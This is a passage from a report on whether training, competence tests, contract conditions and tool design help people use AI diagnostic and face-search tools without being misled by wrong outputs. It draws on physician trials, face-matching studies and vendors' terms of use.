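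*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested what happens when the model is wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six vignettes each and could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o for each one. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Half the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

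| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the error group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the error group's share of correct top diagnoses was about 29 points lower on the three cases with wrong ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never saw a wrong recommendation could not be misled by it, so the drop was probably larger among those who saw one.

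### What the trials leave open

Neither trial measures what the training added, because everyone in both, including the control groups, had taken a course. The researchers randomised access to the model in one trial and the planted errors in the other. The report of the 58-physician trial concludes that AI education is critically needed, but physicians without the course might have gained just as much from GPT-4o. The planted-error trial doesn't show that the course failed either, since untrained physicians might have followed the errors even more often.

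The American physicians in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial are an imperfect substitute for the missing untrained group. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher, so the physicians using it achieved about a ninth of the possible improvement. The physicians in Pakistan achieved about 70% of theirs.

But this comparison is between physicians in different countries, who worked on different cases with different versions of the model. The Americans also scored far higher than the Pakistani physicians when neither group used a model. Physicians who find a case hard have more reason to accept a suggestion, whether or not they have taken a course. Low unaided scores also leave room for large gains. The German rheumatology students gained 45 points from GPT-4o in a trial that was not about training.

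Researchers could isolate the effect of training by randomly assigning physicians with no AI training to an AI course or an equally long course on another subject. Both groups would use the same tool on the same cases, including some where its output is wrong, and graders would not know which course each physician had taken. Each physician should also do some cases without the tool, so that researchers can tell whether the course improved the use of AI or diagnosis in general.

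The trial would have to measure how often physicians accept good advice as well as how often they resist bad advice, because a course can simply make them suspicious of all advice. In the CORA study, physicians kept 31 of the 48 right answers that the tool contradicted and accepted 110 of its 171 valid corrections. Suppose a course made them warier, so that they kept 41 of the 48 but accepted only 92 of the 171. Relative self-reliance would rise from 65% to 85%, but the physicians would make eight fewer right decisions.

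Such a trial would be feasible. If untrained physicians catch 40% of the tool's errors and trained ones catch 55%, researchers need about 170 independent errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each physician sees three errors, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, they need about 68 physicians per group, or 136 in all, compared with 44 in the planted-error trial.

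No one appears to have published a trial like this with clinicians. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested 326 physicians before and after a course, a design that cannot separate the effect of the course from that of using AI or of taking a similar test twice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians to see on-screen warnings or not, but all of them had already had AI training.

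The result may not be positive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that several common interventions had a neutral or negative effect on reliance. People who lack expertise in a task also tend to rely more on the AI, especially as the task gets harder. This fits the coding experiment described earlier, in which skill in Python helped people catch defects but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true in medicine, a nurse might gain more from a course on heart rhythms than from one on AI.

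### Training people to compare faces

Research on face comparison comes closer to an answer because some of it compares people who took a course with people who did not. It also shows how hard the operator's task is. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a passport photo above the eight most similar faces that commercial software had found in a database of more than a million. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the same person or decide that the person was absent. The person appeared in half of the lists.

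| Group | Number of people | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who checked such lists daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had limited training and an average of eight years in the job, but they did no better than untrained people. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. They were about as likely as everyone else to miss a person who was present.

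On a benchmark with police mugshots, the same software had placed the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches. White and colleagues estimate that operators' errors would roughly halve the accuracy of the whole system in conditions like those they tested. Such software makes the operator's job harder by returning lookalikes. The passport photos in this test were sharp and face-on, though the two photos of the same person were often taken years apart. A detective working from a surveillance camera still may find the comparison harder.

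A training course might close the gap between officers and examiners. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) tested four courses that police and passport agencies use. People took face-matching tests before and after each course, and comparison groups took the same tests before and after either unrelated training or training already shown to be ineffective.

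| Course | People who took it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None detected |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None detected |
| Three days in person | 32 trainees from a UK police service | Small gains, not on every test |

For the online courses, the results were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. For the half-day course the ratio was between 5 and 14, which is weaker evidence of no effect. Yet 93% of the people who took the half-day course believed that it had made them more accurate, so a developer relying on feedback forms would have judged the course a success.

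The content of the courses may explain some of the failure. Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven of them and found that fewer than half told trainees that the task is difficult, and only two mentioned error rates. The international guidelines for such courses come from a group of agencies called the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, and they cited no research showing that the recommended training works. The FBI's 2023 policy requires its courses to follow that group's guidance.

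A more focused method has done somewhat better. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes a course that taught people to compare faces region by region and focus on the most informative parts, such as the ears. Accuracy rose by 6%. Even if passport officers gained six percentage points on the candidate-list task, they would still be about 15 points behind the examiners.

*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, recommends practice with feedback on varied photos of the same person and of different people. Examiners get such feedback over years of working with other specialists. An officer who looks at a candidate list a few times a month seldom finds out whether the choice was right, and so learns little from experience alone.

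These studies measured perception, and training may work better for teaching facts. The officer who arrested Killinger believed that software could be 100% certain, a mistake that an instructor can correct in minutes. The face-matching tests did not examine whether officers act on such knowledge when they receive a match, or whether a course leads a detective to check where a suspect was on the day of the crime.

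### Choosing people with natural ability

Some people are much better at comparing faces than others. In White and colleagues' test, individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and their scores were unrelated to their years of service. Such differences tend to be stable from one test to another, so the researchers propose that agencies choose staff by testing them, which could improve accuracy at little cost.

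*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that participants who did very well with help from a face-matching algorithm tended to be those who were already accurate without it. They were members of the public recruited online, so the result may not hold for police. Their trust in automation also rose after they used the algorithm, which is a reason to retest people who pass.

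The examiners' higher scores do not show how much selection could achieve. There were only seven examiners, and they might have had natural talent, learned from colleagues or stayed in the job because they were good at it. They were also wrong in about three of every ten decisions. If an agency picks its top scorers from one short test, some will have been lucky and will do worse on the next test.

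Selection also means that fewer people run searches and more people act on searches they did not run. The US Marshals Service cut its active Clearview accounts from 103 to three, though it removed people who did not need access instead of testing who was good at the task. The three remaining users had all completed the training, and according to GAO they run searches and review the results for everyone else. The investigators who receive those results, like the recipients in the American arrests, rely on searches they did not run.

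### Whether skill lasts

Skilled operators may lose their skill. The most often cited evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study in Sánchez's review. In the three months after their clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths about a fifth less often than before. Medical Economics treats the study as documenting a loss of skill, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that.

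The decline may reflect changes in the patients or the season. The doctors may also have been just as able to find the growths but less attentive on days without the software, in which case a reminder might restore their performance and a training course would be wasted. In a stronger study, researchers would switch the software off on randomly chosen days, compare clinics with and without AI, and follow the doctors for longer than three months. They would also need to include beginners, who may never acquire a skill that the software supplies from the start.

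In the AMA's survey, 70% of physicians were concerned that AI would cause students and residents to lose skills, and 40% were concerned about their colleagues, but only 28% were concerned about themselves. Since the respondents are one another's colleagues, some are probably too optimistic about their own skills, which is another reason to measure skill instead of asking people about it.

Training on a tool can also go out of date when the tool changes. A physician who has learned to look for GPT-4o's typical mistakes may miss the different ones a newer model makes. The Marshals Service requires a refresher every year, but a developer may replace its model several times in that time.

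### Fargo's training rule

Eight months after Lipps's arrest, the Fargo Police Department adopted a rule on face searches that includes training. *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (25 March 2026) lists nine training topics, including the limits of the technology, the interpretation of results, the principles of comparing faces, and automation bias. A coordinator must record each authorised member's training.

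The policy's wording is weaker than the list suggests. Officers who may need face recognition "should" receive initial training and periodic refreshers, and "should" demonstrate that they understand the material. The policy uses "shall" elsewhere, such as in requiring officers to document every search, so the choice of word probably matters. The coordinator is also responsible for confirming that authorised users have completed approved training, which comes closer to a requirement. But the policy does not set a number of hours, a date for the refresher, a test or a pass mark, so a detective could satisfy it by sitting through a presentation.

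The procedural rules go further. Officers may send photos only to approved intelligence centres, such as the one run by the state, and may not use another police department's search. That ban addresses the misunderstanding behind Lipps's arrest more directly than a lecture on bias. Officers should submit every available image of the suspect. They must record how many leads the search produced and what other evidence supports the identification, and a supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor.

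Fargo's officers do not run the searches, so they mostly need to know how to handle the results, for example by asking which image the centre used and how many other candidates it found. The policy also calls for a monthly review of searches and case outcomes. The coordinator could compare those outcomes with the training records to begin to learn whether the training helps, although a city of Fargo's size may have too few searches for a clear answer.

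### What a competence certificate would have to measure

A certificate is useful to a developer only if it shows what a person can do with the tool. Attendance is poor evidence of that, and so is confidence, as the half-day face course showed. The holder should have passed a practical test that covers each part of the job. A face search test would require the operator to reject an unusable probe image, recognise a candidate list that does not include the culprit and find evidence other than appearance that could clear the top candidate. A test for the heart-reading software would require the operator to repeat a recording spoiled by shivering and notice when the words on the screen do not match the trace.

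Like a user test, training needs real errors from the tool, realistic time pressure, and enough correct outputs that someone who rejects everything will fail. Some cases should omit the tool's output, to provide a baseline for detecting a later loss of skill.

The hardest part of certifying operators is the number of cases each person must complete. In a user test, the cases can be divided among a group of operators, but certification requires assessing each person individually. If the pass mark were a catch rate of 60%, for example, each operator would need to complete enough cases to show whether they met it.

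| Operator's true catch rate | Chance of passing with 10 planted errors | Chance of passing with 40 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 1% |
| 70% | 85% | 94% |

If a test contains ten errors, one in six poor operators gets a certificate. Forty errors would separate the two operators well, but if one output in five is wrong, the test needs 200 cases to include that many. That takes an hour at the 18 seconds per case allowed in the passport study. Physicians in Lahore took ten minutes per case, and at that pace the test takes more than 30 hours, which is longer than the course. For slow tasks, the deployer would have to spread the test over months by mixing resolved cases into ordinary work. White and colleagues similarly suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists for face searches.

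A certificate should name the version of the tool and the type of task, and it should expire when either changes substantially. Someone also has to check that people who pass make fewer harmful errors at work than people who fail, because otherwise the pass mark is a guess. People who receive the tool's output need their own test, because a certificate required only of the tool's users would not cover people such as the detective in the Kimberlee Williams case.

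## Setting conditions of access by contract

A competence test offers little protection if operators who fail it can still use the tool. The developer does not employ the operators, so it cannot order a hospital to train its nurses or a police department to discipline a detective. But it can set conditions for access, either in a contract with the deployer or in terms of use that every customer accepts.

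### From a warning to a refusal to sell

The conditions in this table run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Condition | Cost | Evidence of compliance | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Almost nothing | None | The operator ignores it, or the recipient never sees it |
| Promise by the customer | Little | A signature, often from someone who will never use the tool | Nobody checks |
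| Mandatory training | A course and staff time | A record of completion | People attend without becoming more accurate |
| Named and approved users | An administrator's time and separate accounts | A list of users and their log-ins | Colleagues share accounts or ask a user to run the tool for them |
| Proof of competence | A long test for each operator | Individual scores | Skill fades, or the tool changes |
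| Audit rights | Staff time on both sides | Whatever records the customer kept | The developer never uses them, or acts only after harm |
| Suspension | Lost income, and interrupted work for the customer | The customer's account of what it has corrected | The developer hears of the problem too late or does not want to lose the customer |
| Refusal to sell | The whole sale, and any good the tool would have done | Only proof that the buyer is not in the excluded group | The buyer finds another supplier or gets results from another agency |

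Audit and suspension rights are hard to enforce unless the contract defines the customer's duties specifically. For example, a developer will struggle to suspend a customer for breaking a promise to use the tool "responsibly".

Proof of competence is the only condition that measures operator skill directly. The time a reliable test takes depends on the task, and the earlier calculation put it at about an hour for each person who runs face searches and more than 30 hours for each physician. Clearview AI, Anthropic and OpenAI do not list such a test among their conditions.

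Amazon has tried both advice and a ban with its face-matching service, Rekognition. It advised police who used the service to set a threshold of 99% and have a person review the matches. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using the service to match faces in criminal investigations, first for a year and then indefinitely.

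### Clearview AI's contract with a Florida police department

In August 2026 the city of North Port, Florida, announced plans to renew its police department's subscription to Clearview AI, a face-search company that the FBI also uses. The city's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) includes the order form, a signed statement about the product and Clearview's terms of service from March 2026. The department would pay $11,400 for the first year and $28,500 for the second.

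Clearview's terms require every user to complete training before getting access. Clearview controls the log-in, so it could keep each account locked until the user finishes. But the terms don't specify a number of hours, a test or a refresher, and Clearview describes the training it provides as covering "technical use". The customer must provide whatever else is "necessary to ensure lawful and ethical use". Officers also need to know that the top candidate in a search may be an innocent lookalike. This isn't clearly a technical or a legal point, so Clearview and the customer could each assume that the other teaches it.

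This division of labour dates back to at least 2020, when Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company would offer training and compliance features but that police leaders would have to monitor their officers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI to provide tools for responsible facial recognition use*. He also said that setting policy was not the company's job.

Clearview requires the customer to name an administrator, who in North Port is a police commander. The administrator approves each user, can see everyone's search history and can suspend accounts. This should produce a good record of who searched and when. The weakness of this arrangement is that the administrator works for the department that makes the arrests and must report colleagues to Clearview if they break the terms.

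Another clause forbids users from running searches for colleagues without their own licence, unless the order form allows it. This protects Clearview's income by stopping departments from sharing one account. It may also improve safety, since a detective who wants a search has to take the training. But it discourages departments from leaving searches to a few specialists, which is how the US Marshals Service handles them.

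The terms require the customer to verify results independently before relying on them in any legal process, but describe this verification only as "additional research and investigation". An officer could believe that a lineup is enough, as under Jacksonville Beach's order. A stricter clause would require the officer to obtain and record evidence other than appearance.

Clearview AI's October 2020 *Code of Conduct* also forbade users to put search results in any court filing. Such a ban can backfire, because an officer who obeys it may leave any mention of the search out of a warrant application, giving the judge no reason to ask how reliable the search was.

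Clearview may audit a customer only when it suspects misuse or receives a report of it. The customer must then cooperate, and if the audit confirms a breach, Clearview may end the contract or suspend access. It may also suspend access until the customer pays for its actual use, which suggests that the clause is partly about unpaid licences. For other complaints, the terms let Clearview take "any (or no) action" it thinks appropriate.

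An audit of this kind would probably miss cases like those in Florida and North Dakota. The department has to report breaches of the terms but not wrongful arrests. Clearview's records can show how often an officer searched, but only the department's case files can show whether he asked where the suspect was on the day of the crime. Sending someone to read those files could cost much of an $11,400 fee.

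### The 99% claim and its footnote

North Port planned to buy from Clearview without competing bids, so the packet includes a statement by Clearview's chief legal officer on what makes the product unique. He writes that its algorithm "has consistently achieved greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in NIST's tests.

A footnote narrows this claim considerably. The results for demographic groups come from one-to-one tests, in which the software decides whether two photos show the same person, whereas a police search is one-to-many. The footnote also cites one-to-many results for mugshots, webcam pictures, and visa and border photos, but not for surveillance footage.

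The terms of service in the same packet open with a disclaimer that Clearview "makes no guarantees as to the accuracy" of its software. The company warns that performance "can differ from test results under real-world conditions", possibly because of the quality of the probe image or a lack of online photos of the person, and that results may include other people alongside the right person.

The claim and the disclaimer can both be true, but they create very different expectations. Clearview's database holds more than 50 billion images, over a thousand times as many as FACES held in 2022, so it may contain many more lookalikes for any probe photo, and an officer cannot tell how many from the 99% figure. A more useful claim would give the error rate for the kind of photo the department plans to use, including in searches for people who are not in the database.

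### When a result goes to another agency

Clearview's terms of service let a customer distribute search results "for official government use" but place no duty on a recipient at another American agency. The customer does not have to attach the probe image, the number of other candidates or a warning. The customer has the duty to verify, but a department that only forwards a name could argue that it has not relied on the result in a legal process. If West Fargo's police had searched under these terms, the terms would not have bound the Fargo detectives who pursued Angela Lipps.

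Clearview restricts who may receive its results where national security law requires it. Customers may not give results about US residents to people in China, Russia and four other countries, except for some government business. They must report a known violation within five days, with details and supporting documents. The company could write a similar clause to restrict sharing with neighboring police departments.

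OpenAI already sets a contractual condition on who may use its models in medicine. Its healthcare addendum, in a version marked November 2024, requires a software company that builds on OpenAI's models to ensure that only trained, qualified and properly licensed people use the service, or use or disclose its output for healthcare. If the company passes output on to a hospital, it must also ensure that the hospital understands and follows the same rule.

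A face-search developer could adapt this by letting customers share a result only with agencies that have agreed in writing to verify it. It could also require customers to send the probe image and the number of candidates along with the name. The developer still would not see an email that broke the rule, but the sender would have to omit the information deliberately, and the recipient would have a document showing what was missing.

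### What general AI developers require

Clearview sells one tool for one kind of work, but companies that sell general-purpose models set conditions by type of use. The main rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect eight days later. For medical customers, OpenAI adds the healthcare addendum, its *Service terms* (2026) and the sign-up rules in its *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* covers customers who build face recognition into their own products.

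| Terms | Duty | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-risk advice and decisions | "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation" | Anthropic monitors use but does not ask for proof of qualifications |
| OpenAI, tools that give tailored advice | Not "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | OpenAI monitors use but does not ask for proof of a licence |
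| OpenAI, healthcare addendum | "only duly trained and qualified individuals" | The customer's promise |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Healthcare | "always verify the information provided" | The customer's administrators, if they choose to |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Clinicians | The user must be a licensed US clinician | An outside company verifies the licence at sign-up |
| Microsoft, face recognition | "Implement meaningful human oversight" | Microsoft approves the customer's planned use in advance |

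Anthropic's rule is the most detailed about the reviewer. The reviewer needs enough training or experience in the field to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and must review it before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out. In medicine, the rule covers diagnosing, treating and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results. Anthropic bans outright any use that makes or suggests decisions to investigate, arrest or charge someone.

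The rule now seems to apply more widely than it did in 2025, when Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited it to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current version applies to anyone who uses the model for a high-risk recommendation, which would include a hospital's internal decision about a patient.

The word "meaningfully" is weak because the policy sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A doctor who signs forty recommendations in ten minutes still has the right licence and the authority to change them. Anthropic can monitor what people type into its models, but the review usually happens elsewhere.

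OpenAI used to check more before granting access. According to the changelog in its usage policies, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve applications built on its models. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. The 2026 version provides for advance approval of only a few uses, including law enforcement, where OpenAI apparently sees the greatest risk.

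OpenAI's rule on licensed advice seems to have changed. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version that barred users from "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. The current wording covers people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so a patient who asks ChatGPT about her own symptoms does not appear to break it.

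Unlike Clearview's terms, the healthcare addendum requires OpenAI's customers to test the service for accuracy in their intended uses and to tell their own customers about the limitations of the output. The test results would be very useful to OpenAI if the tests involved representative users. But the addendum does not require OpenAI's customers to send it the results, or a list of the people they consider qualified.

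Privacy rules make these duties harder to check. OpenAI (2026) lets customers send patient data through its programming interface only if their account has zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. Under zero retention, OpenAI does not save or log the content for human review. This protects patients' records, but OpenAI may see least of how people use its models in health care, where its requirements for them are strictest. The hospital can still check whether its staff meet these duties, so it may have to supply the evidence itself.

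OpenAI's service terms exclude diagnosis and treatment from the intended uses of its services, yet its help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians lists "Reasoning through differentials", which means working through possible diagnoses, among the tool's common uses. OpenAI would reply that the tool supports a clinician who remains responsible, but that clinician can't easily tell from the two documents which uses the company considers safe. Bloomberg Government reports that AI companies use disclaimers like these to shift liability to users, and a clause written for that purpose may not change what anyone does.

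A narrow prohibition is clearer. OpenAI tells customers not to use ChatGPT for Healthcare to analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiogram waveforms. A nurse can understand that rule without knowing anything about language models, and software could enforce much of it.

To use ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists need a national provider number and a licence that an outside company can verify (*New version of ChatGPT launches for clinicians*, Optometry Times, April 2026). The check is cheap enough for OpenAI to offer the product free. But it confirms a person's profession, not their skill with the tool, and the physicians who followed planted errors in Lahore were all licensed. The check also applies to only one version of ChatGPT, so a nurse who fails it can ask the ordinary version the same question.

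OpenAI applies a tighter condition to prescriptions. A plugin described in its *ChatGPT for Healthcare* sends them only for verified clinicians, requires a prescriber to review and authorise each one, and excludes controlled substances. The developer therefore gets a record when an output becomes an action, but the record can't show how carefully the prescriber reviewed the prescription.

Microsoft checks customers before granting access. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022), new customers have had to register and get approval since June 2022 to use software that identifies or verifies faces. Under the same policy, existing customers had a year to apply, and approval depended on who they were and what they planned to do. This check can stop an unsuitable project before it starts, but it is less suited to finding an unskilled operator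 in an approved company. Microsoft goes further with American police departments and prohibits use of its face recognition "by or for" them, which also rules out searches run by a contractor on their behalf.

### What drug programmes show about gates

For decades, the FDA has required manufacturers of some dangerous medicines to run programmes that control who may prescribe or dispense them. Two of these programmes had very different results.

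Clozapine treats schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy a patient's white blood cells. From 1990, American pharmacies could supply it only if the patient had a recent blood test. In 1998 Honigfeld and colleagues reported that the manufacturer's registry of about 99,500 patients had recorded 12 deaths from this side effect in five years. Earlier experience had suggested there might be as many as 149. The comparison is with a forecast rather than a control group, so the true effect is uncertain, but the difference is large.

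The clozapine programme also placed a large burden on prescribers and pharmacies. It later required prescribers to become certified and pharmacies to get an authorisation before dispensing. When a new computer system started in November 2021, doctors and pharmacists had so much trouble with it that the FDA temporarily let pharmacies dispense without the authorisation. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring back psychosis, so authorisation problems that interrupted treatment could harm patients. In 2025 the FDA decided that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks without the programme, and ended it.

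The other programme, which began in 2012, covered fast-acting fentanyl for cancer pain. These products can kill a patient who is not already used to opioids. To prescribe them to outpatients, doctors had to study the risks, pass a knowledge test and enrol. Many doctors who passed the test still prescribed them to patients who were not used to opioids. Rollman and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that these patients made up between about 35% and 55% of those who received the products. The FDA later required doctors to document the patient's tolerance with every prescription.

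The clozapine programme required fresh evidence about each patient, while the original fentanyl programme relied mainly on what a doctor had once learned. The comparison favours conditions that apply at each risky use, though two programmes are too few to settle which design is better, and the drugs differ in many other ways. The equivalent for a face search would be a rule that officers may not seek a warrant until the file contains evidence other than appearance. The customer could send the developer a sample of those records every few months. Fargo's new policy already requires officers to record such evidence, so a department like Fargo's would have little extra work.

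### Customers who go elsewhere

A developer that sets strict conditions may lose customers to one that does not, or to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account that the developer could suspend. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The FDA's programmes largely avoid the problem because they cover every legal supplier of the drug, whereas an AI company can bind only its own customers.

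Whether a gate reduces harm depends on how many of the excluded customers switch and on what they switch to:

**the gate reduces harm if share who switch × relative harm of the replacement < 1**

Suppose customers excluded by a contract condition can switch to another tool that causes twice as much harm per customer as the original. If more than half of them switch, the condition increases total harm instead of reducing it. A developer should therefore find out what its customers would use instead before it imposes a condition that many of them can't meet.

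The history of police face search partly supports the objection. Microsoft and Amazon withdrew in 2020, and American police continued to run searches with other companies' software. The two companies' withdrawal may still have reduced the number of searches, and it kept their own tools out of later arrests.

A supplier with few close rivals is less likely to lose a sale by setting conditions. Clearview tells North Port that it is the sole provider of its combination of features, and the city cites this kind of uniqueness as its reason for not seeking other bids. If that is true, Clearview can ask the department to verify and document its results without much fear of losing the sale. A general chatbot has many substitutes, so its developer has less power to impose conditions on ordinary questions, but more on features that are hard to copy, such as a direct connection to a pharmacy.

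Many conditions are also easy for the customer to meet. A department is unlikely to change suppliers over a requirement to attach the probe image to a result, but it might over a 30-hour examination for every physician.

### Small clinics and the cost of exclusion

Strict access conditions can also keep a tool from the people it would help most. A large hospital can appoint an administrator and spread the cost of a course over hundreds of staff, but a clinic with three nurses cannot. In the pathology and stroke studies, less experienced doctors gained the most from AI assistance.

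Restricting access by credentials makes this problem worse. Physicians who rated the notes of clinical officers at Penda Health in Kenya found that the officers made fewer errors with AI Consult. The officers could not sign up for ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is open only to four professions in the United States. OpenAI plans to extend it to other countries, but a list of professions will still be a poor guide to who can use the tool well.

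A better condition of access would be a test of how well people perform with the tool. In the earlier invented example, a novice was right in 60% of cases alone and 87.5% with a good tool. Keeping that novice out would mean 275 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000 cases. With a tool that was right only half the time, the novice's accuracy fell to 57.5%, so keeping the novice out would mean 25 more correct decisions. The same person should therefore get access to one tool and not the other, and no licence check could determine which.

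The developer can lower the cost for small customers by providing the test free online and letting clinics share an administrator. It can also grant access in stages. A clinic without a cardiologist might be allowed to use software that reads ECGs to decide which patients to refer, but a doctor elsewhere would have to read the ECG before the clinic started a patient on a blood thinner. The clinic would get some of the benefit while its staff built up the evidence for wider access.

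The case for leniency toward small operators is weaker in policing than in medicine. A patient at a small clinic bears the risk of a wrong reading but may also benefit from a correct one. When a small police department misuses a face search, the department gets a lead, while the person it identifies may be wrongly jailed. The department's need for the tool is therefore a poor reason to waive a condition that protects other people.

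## Designing the tool to need less skill

The design of a tool affects everyone who uses it, including a nurse who started last week, whereas a contract binds only the customer who signs it and a course reaches only the people who attend. Design can also reach recipients, whom the developer never meets, if the file that one agency sends to another includes the limits of the result. But almost every safeguard built into a tool takes time or holds back some good results.

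| What went wrong | Design measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Police searched with a photo of a screen | Reject the image and explain why | Some searches give no result |
| A user left out that a headache was sudden | Ask before giving advice | Longer sessions |
| An officer took "93%" as near-certainty | Show how many strangers would score as high | Police may drop some good leads |
| Fargo's detectives did not know which photo West Fargo had searched with | Put the probe image in the exported file | Little, but the sender can still retype the name |
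| Clinicians changed right answers to the tool's wrong ones | Ask for the operator's answer first | Time, and less use of good advice |
| Nobody checked where a suspect had been | Require a record of other evidence | Paperwork that people may fake |

### Stopping bad inputs

Software can measure blur, glare and the angle of the head before it runs a face search. Such a check might have stopped the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest. But rejecting images leaves some people without a result, as happened with the eye-screening software in Thailand.

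Suppose 200 of 1,000 eye photographs are poor, and the software is wrong on 5% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. If it reads them all, it makes 40 + 60 = 100 errors. If it rejects the poor ones, it makes only 40, but 200 patients get no answer. Suppose instead that the software immediately alerts the nurse that the room is too bright, the nurse retakes the poor photographs, and half of the new ones are good. Another 100 patients then get a reading, with about five more errors. The remaining 100 still need a person to look at their photographs, so the developer has to plan for them before the tool goes on sale.

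Warning about a poor input is less strict than rejecting it, but it leaves the decision to the operator, who needs skill to make it. A warning makes sense when no better input is available, as when a detective has only one blurred photo. The warning then has to stay attached to the result.

Missing facts are harder to detect than a blurred image, because the software has to recognise what the user left out. In the British trial with members of the public, one participant did not mention that a headache had come on suddenly. A tool could ask every user who reports a severe headache whether it came on suddenly before giving advice.

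The lung cancer tool that Wang and colleagues tested also lists missing facts and links each one to the plan. In one example, a 68-year-old patient needed oxygen all the time, and their cancer had possibly returned after surgery. The tool listed open questions, such as whether tests would confirm the cancer's return and whether the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. It proposed local treatment if the answers were favourable, palliative care if they were not, and a cautious option followed by reassessment if they stayed unclear. Physicians with the tool covered the information that could change a decision more fully than physicians with only the reference library. The study can't show how much of that came from the list of missing facts, because the tool offered much else.

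Not every model is good at asking questions. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports a study in which researchers took 21 language models through clinical scenarios step by step. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses and planning tests. For dangerous symptoms, a developer may therefore do better to use a fixed set of questions written by doctors than to let the model choose what to ask.

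The tool can also list the information it did not receive, for example "onset of headache: not stated". This takes almost no extra effort, and a doctor who was not present can see what is missing when reading the result later.

### Showing a result without false certainty

A face-search tool could display a sentence such as "About 38 unrelated images in this database would score this high" (the figure from the earlier example) instead of a percentage, so that a sergeant would have no percentage to forward. The developer would have to estimate that number from test data, and the estimate would be too low for poor photos and for groups with more false matches. The developer should also test the wording on users, since visual explanations did not stop biased advice from misleading clinicians, and citations may have made wrong answers more convincing.

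A threshold goes further by returning nothing when the best score is too low. Bokov and colleagues cite work on medical text in which a system became more reliable when it could decline to answer uncertain cases. In the earlier example of 100 face searches, the top candidate was the culprit 40 times and an innocent person 60 times. A threshold that removed 90% of the innocent candidates and 20% of the true ones would leave 6 innocent people and 32 culprits.

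| | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Culprits returned | 40 | 32 |
| Innocent people returned | 60 | 6 |
| Chance that a returned name is right | 40% | 84% |
| Wrongful arrests if police clear 95% of innocent people | 3 | 0.3 |

Without the threshold, police would have to clear 99.5% of innocent candidates to do as well. The six innocent people who remain with the threshold are the closest lookalikes, so police would probably clear a smaller share of them. Even if police cleared only 80%, they would make 1.2 wrongful arrests instead of three. They would also lose eight leads, and a police department may object to that more than to any training course.

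A fixed score doesn't give the same protection in every database:

**expected innocent images above the threshold = unrelated images in the database × share of them that score above it**

If only about one search in ten is to return an image of the wrong person, a database of 38.5 million images needs a match threshold that only one such image in 385 million would pass. For Clearview's 50 billion images, the threshold would have to be high enough that only one in 500 billion would pass. The threshold has to rise as the customer adds photos.

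The default setting matters too, because many customers never change it. Amazon advised police to use a confidence threshold of 99% with Rekognition, but the service's default was 80%. In 2018 the ACLU used the default to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos and got 28 false matches. If a developer thinks a lower threshold is unsafe for police, it can prevent police accounts from using one.

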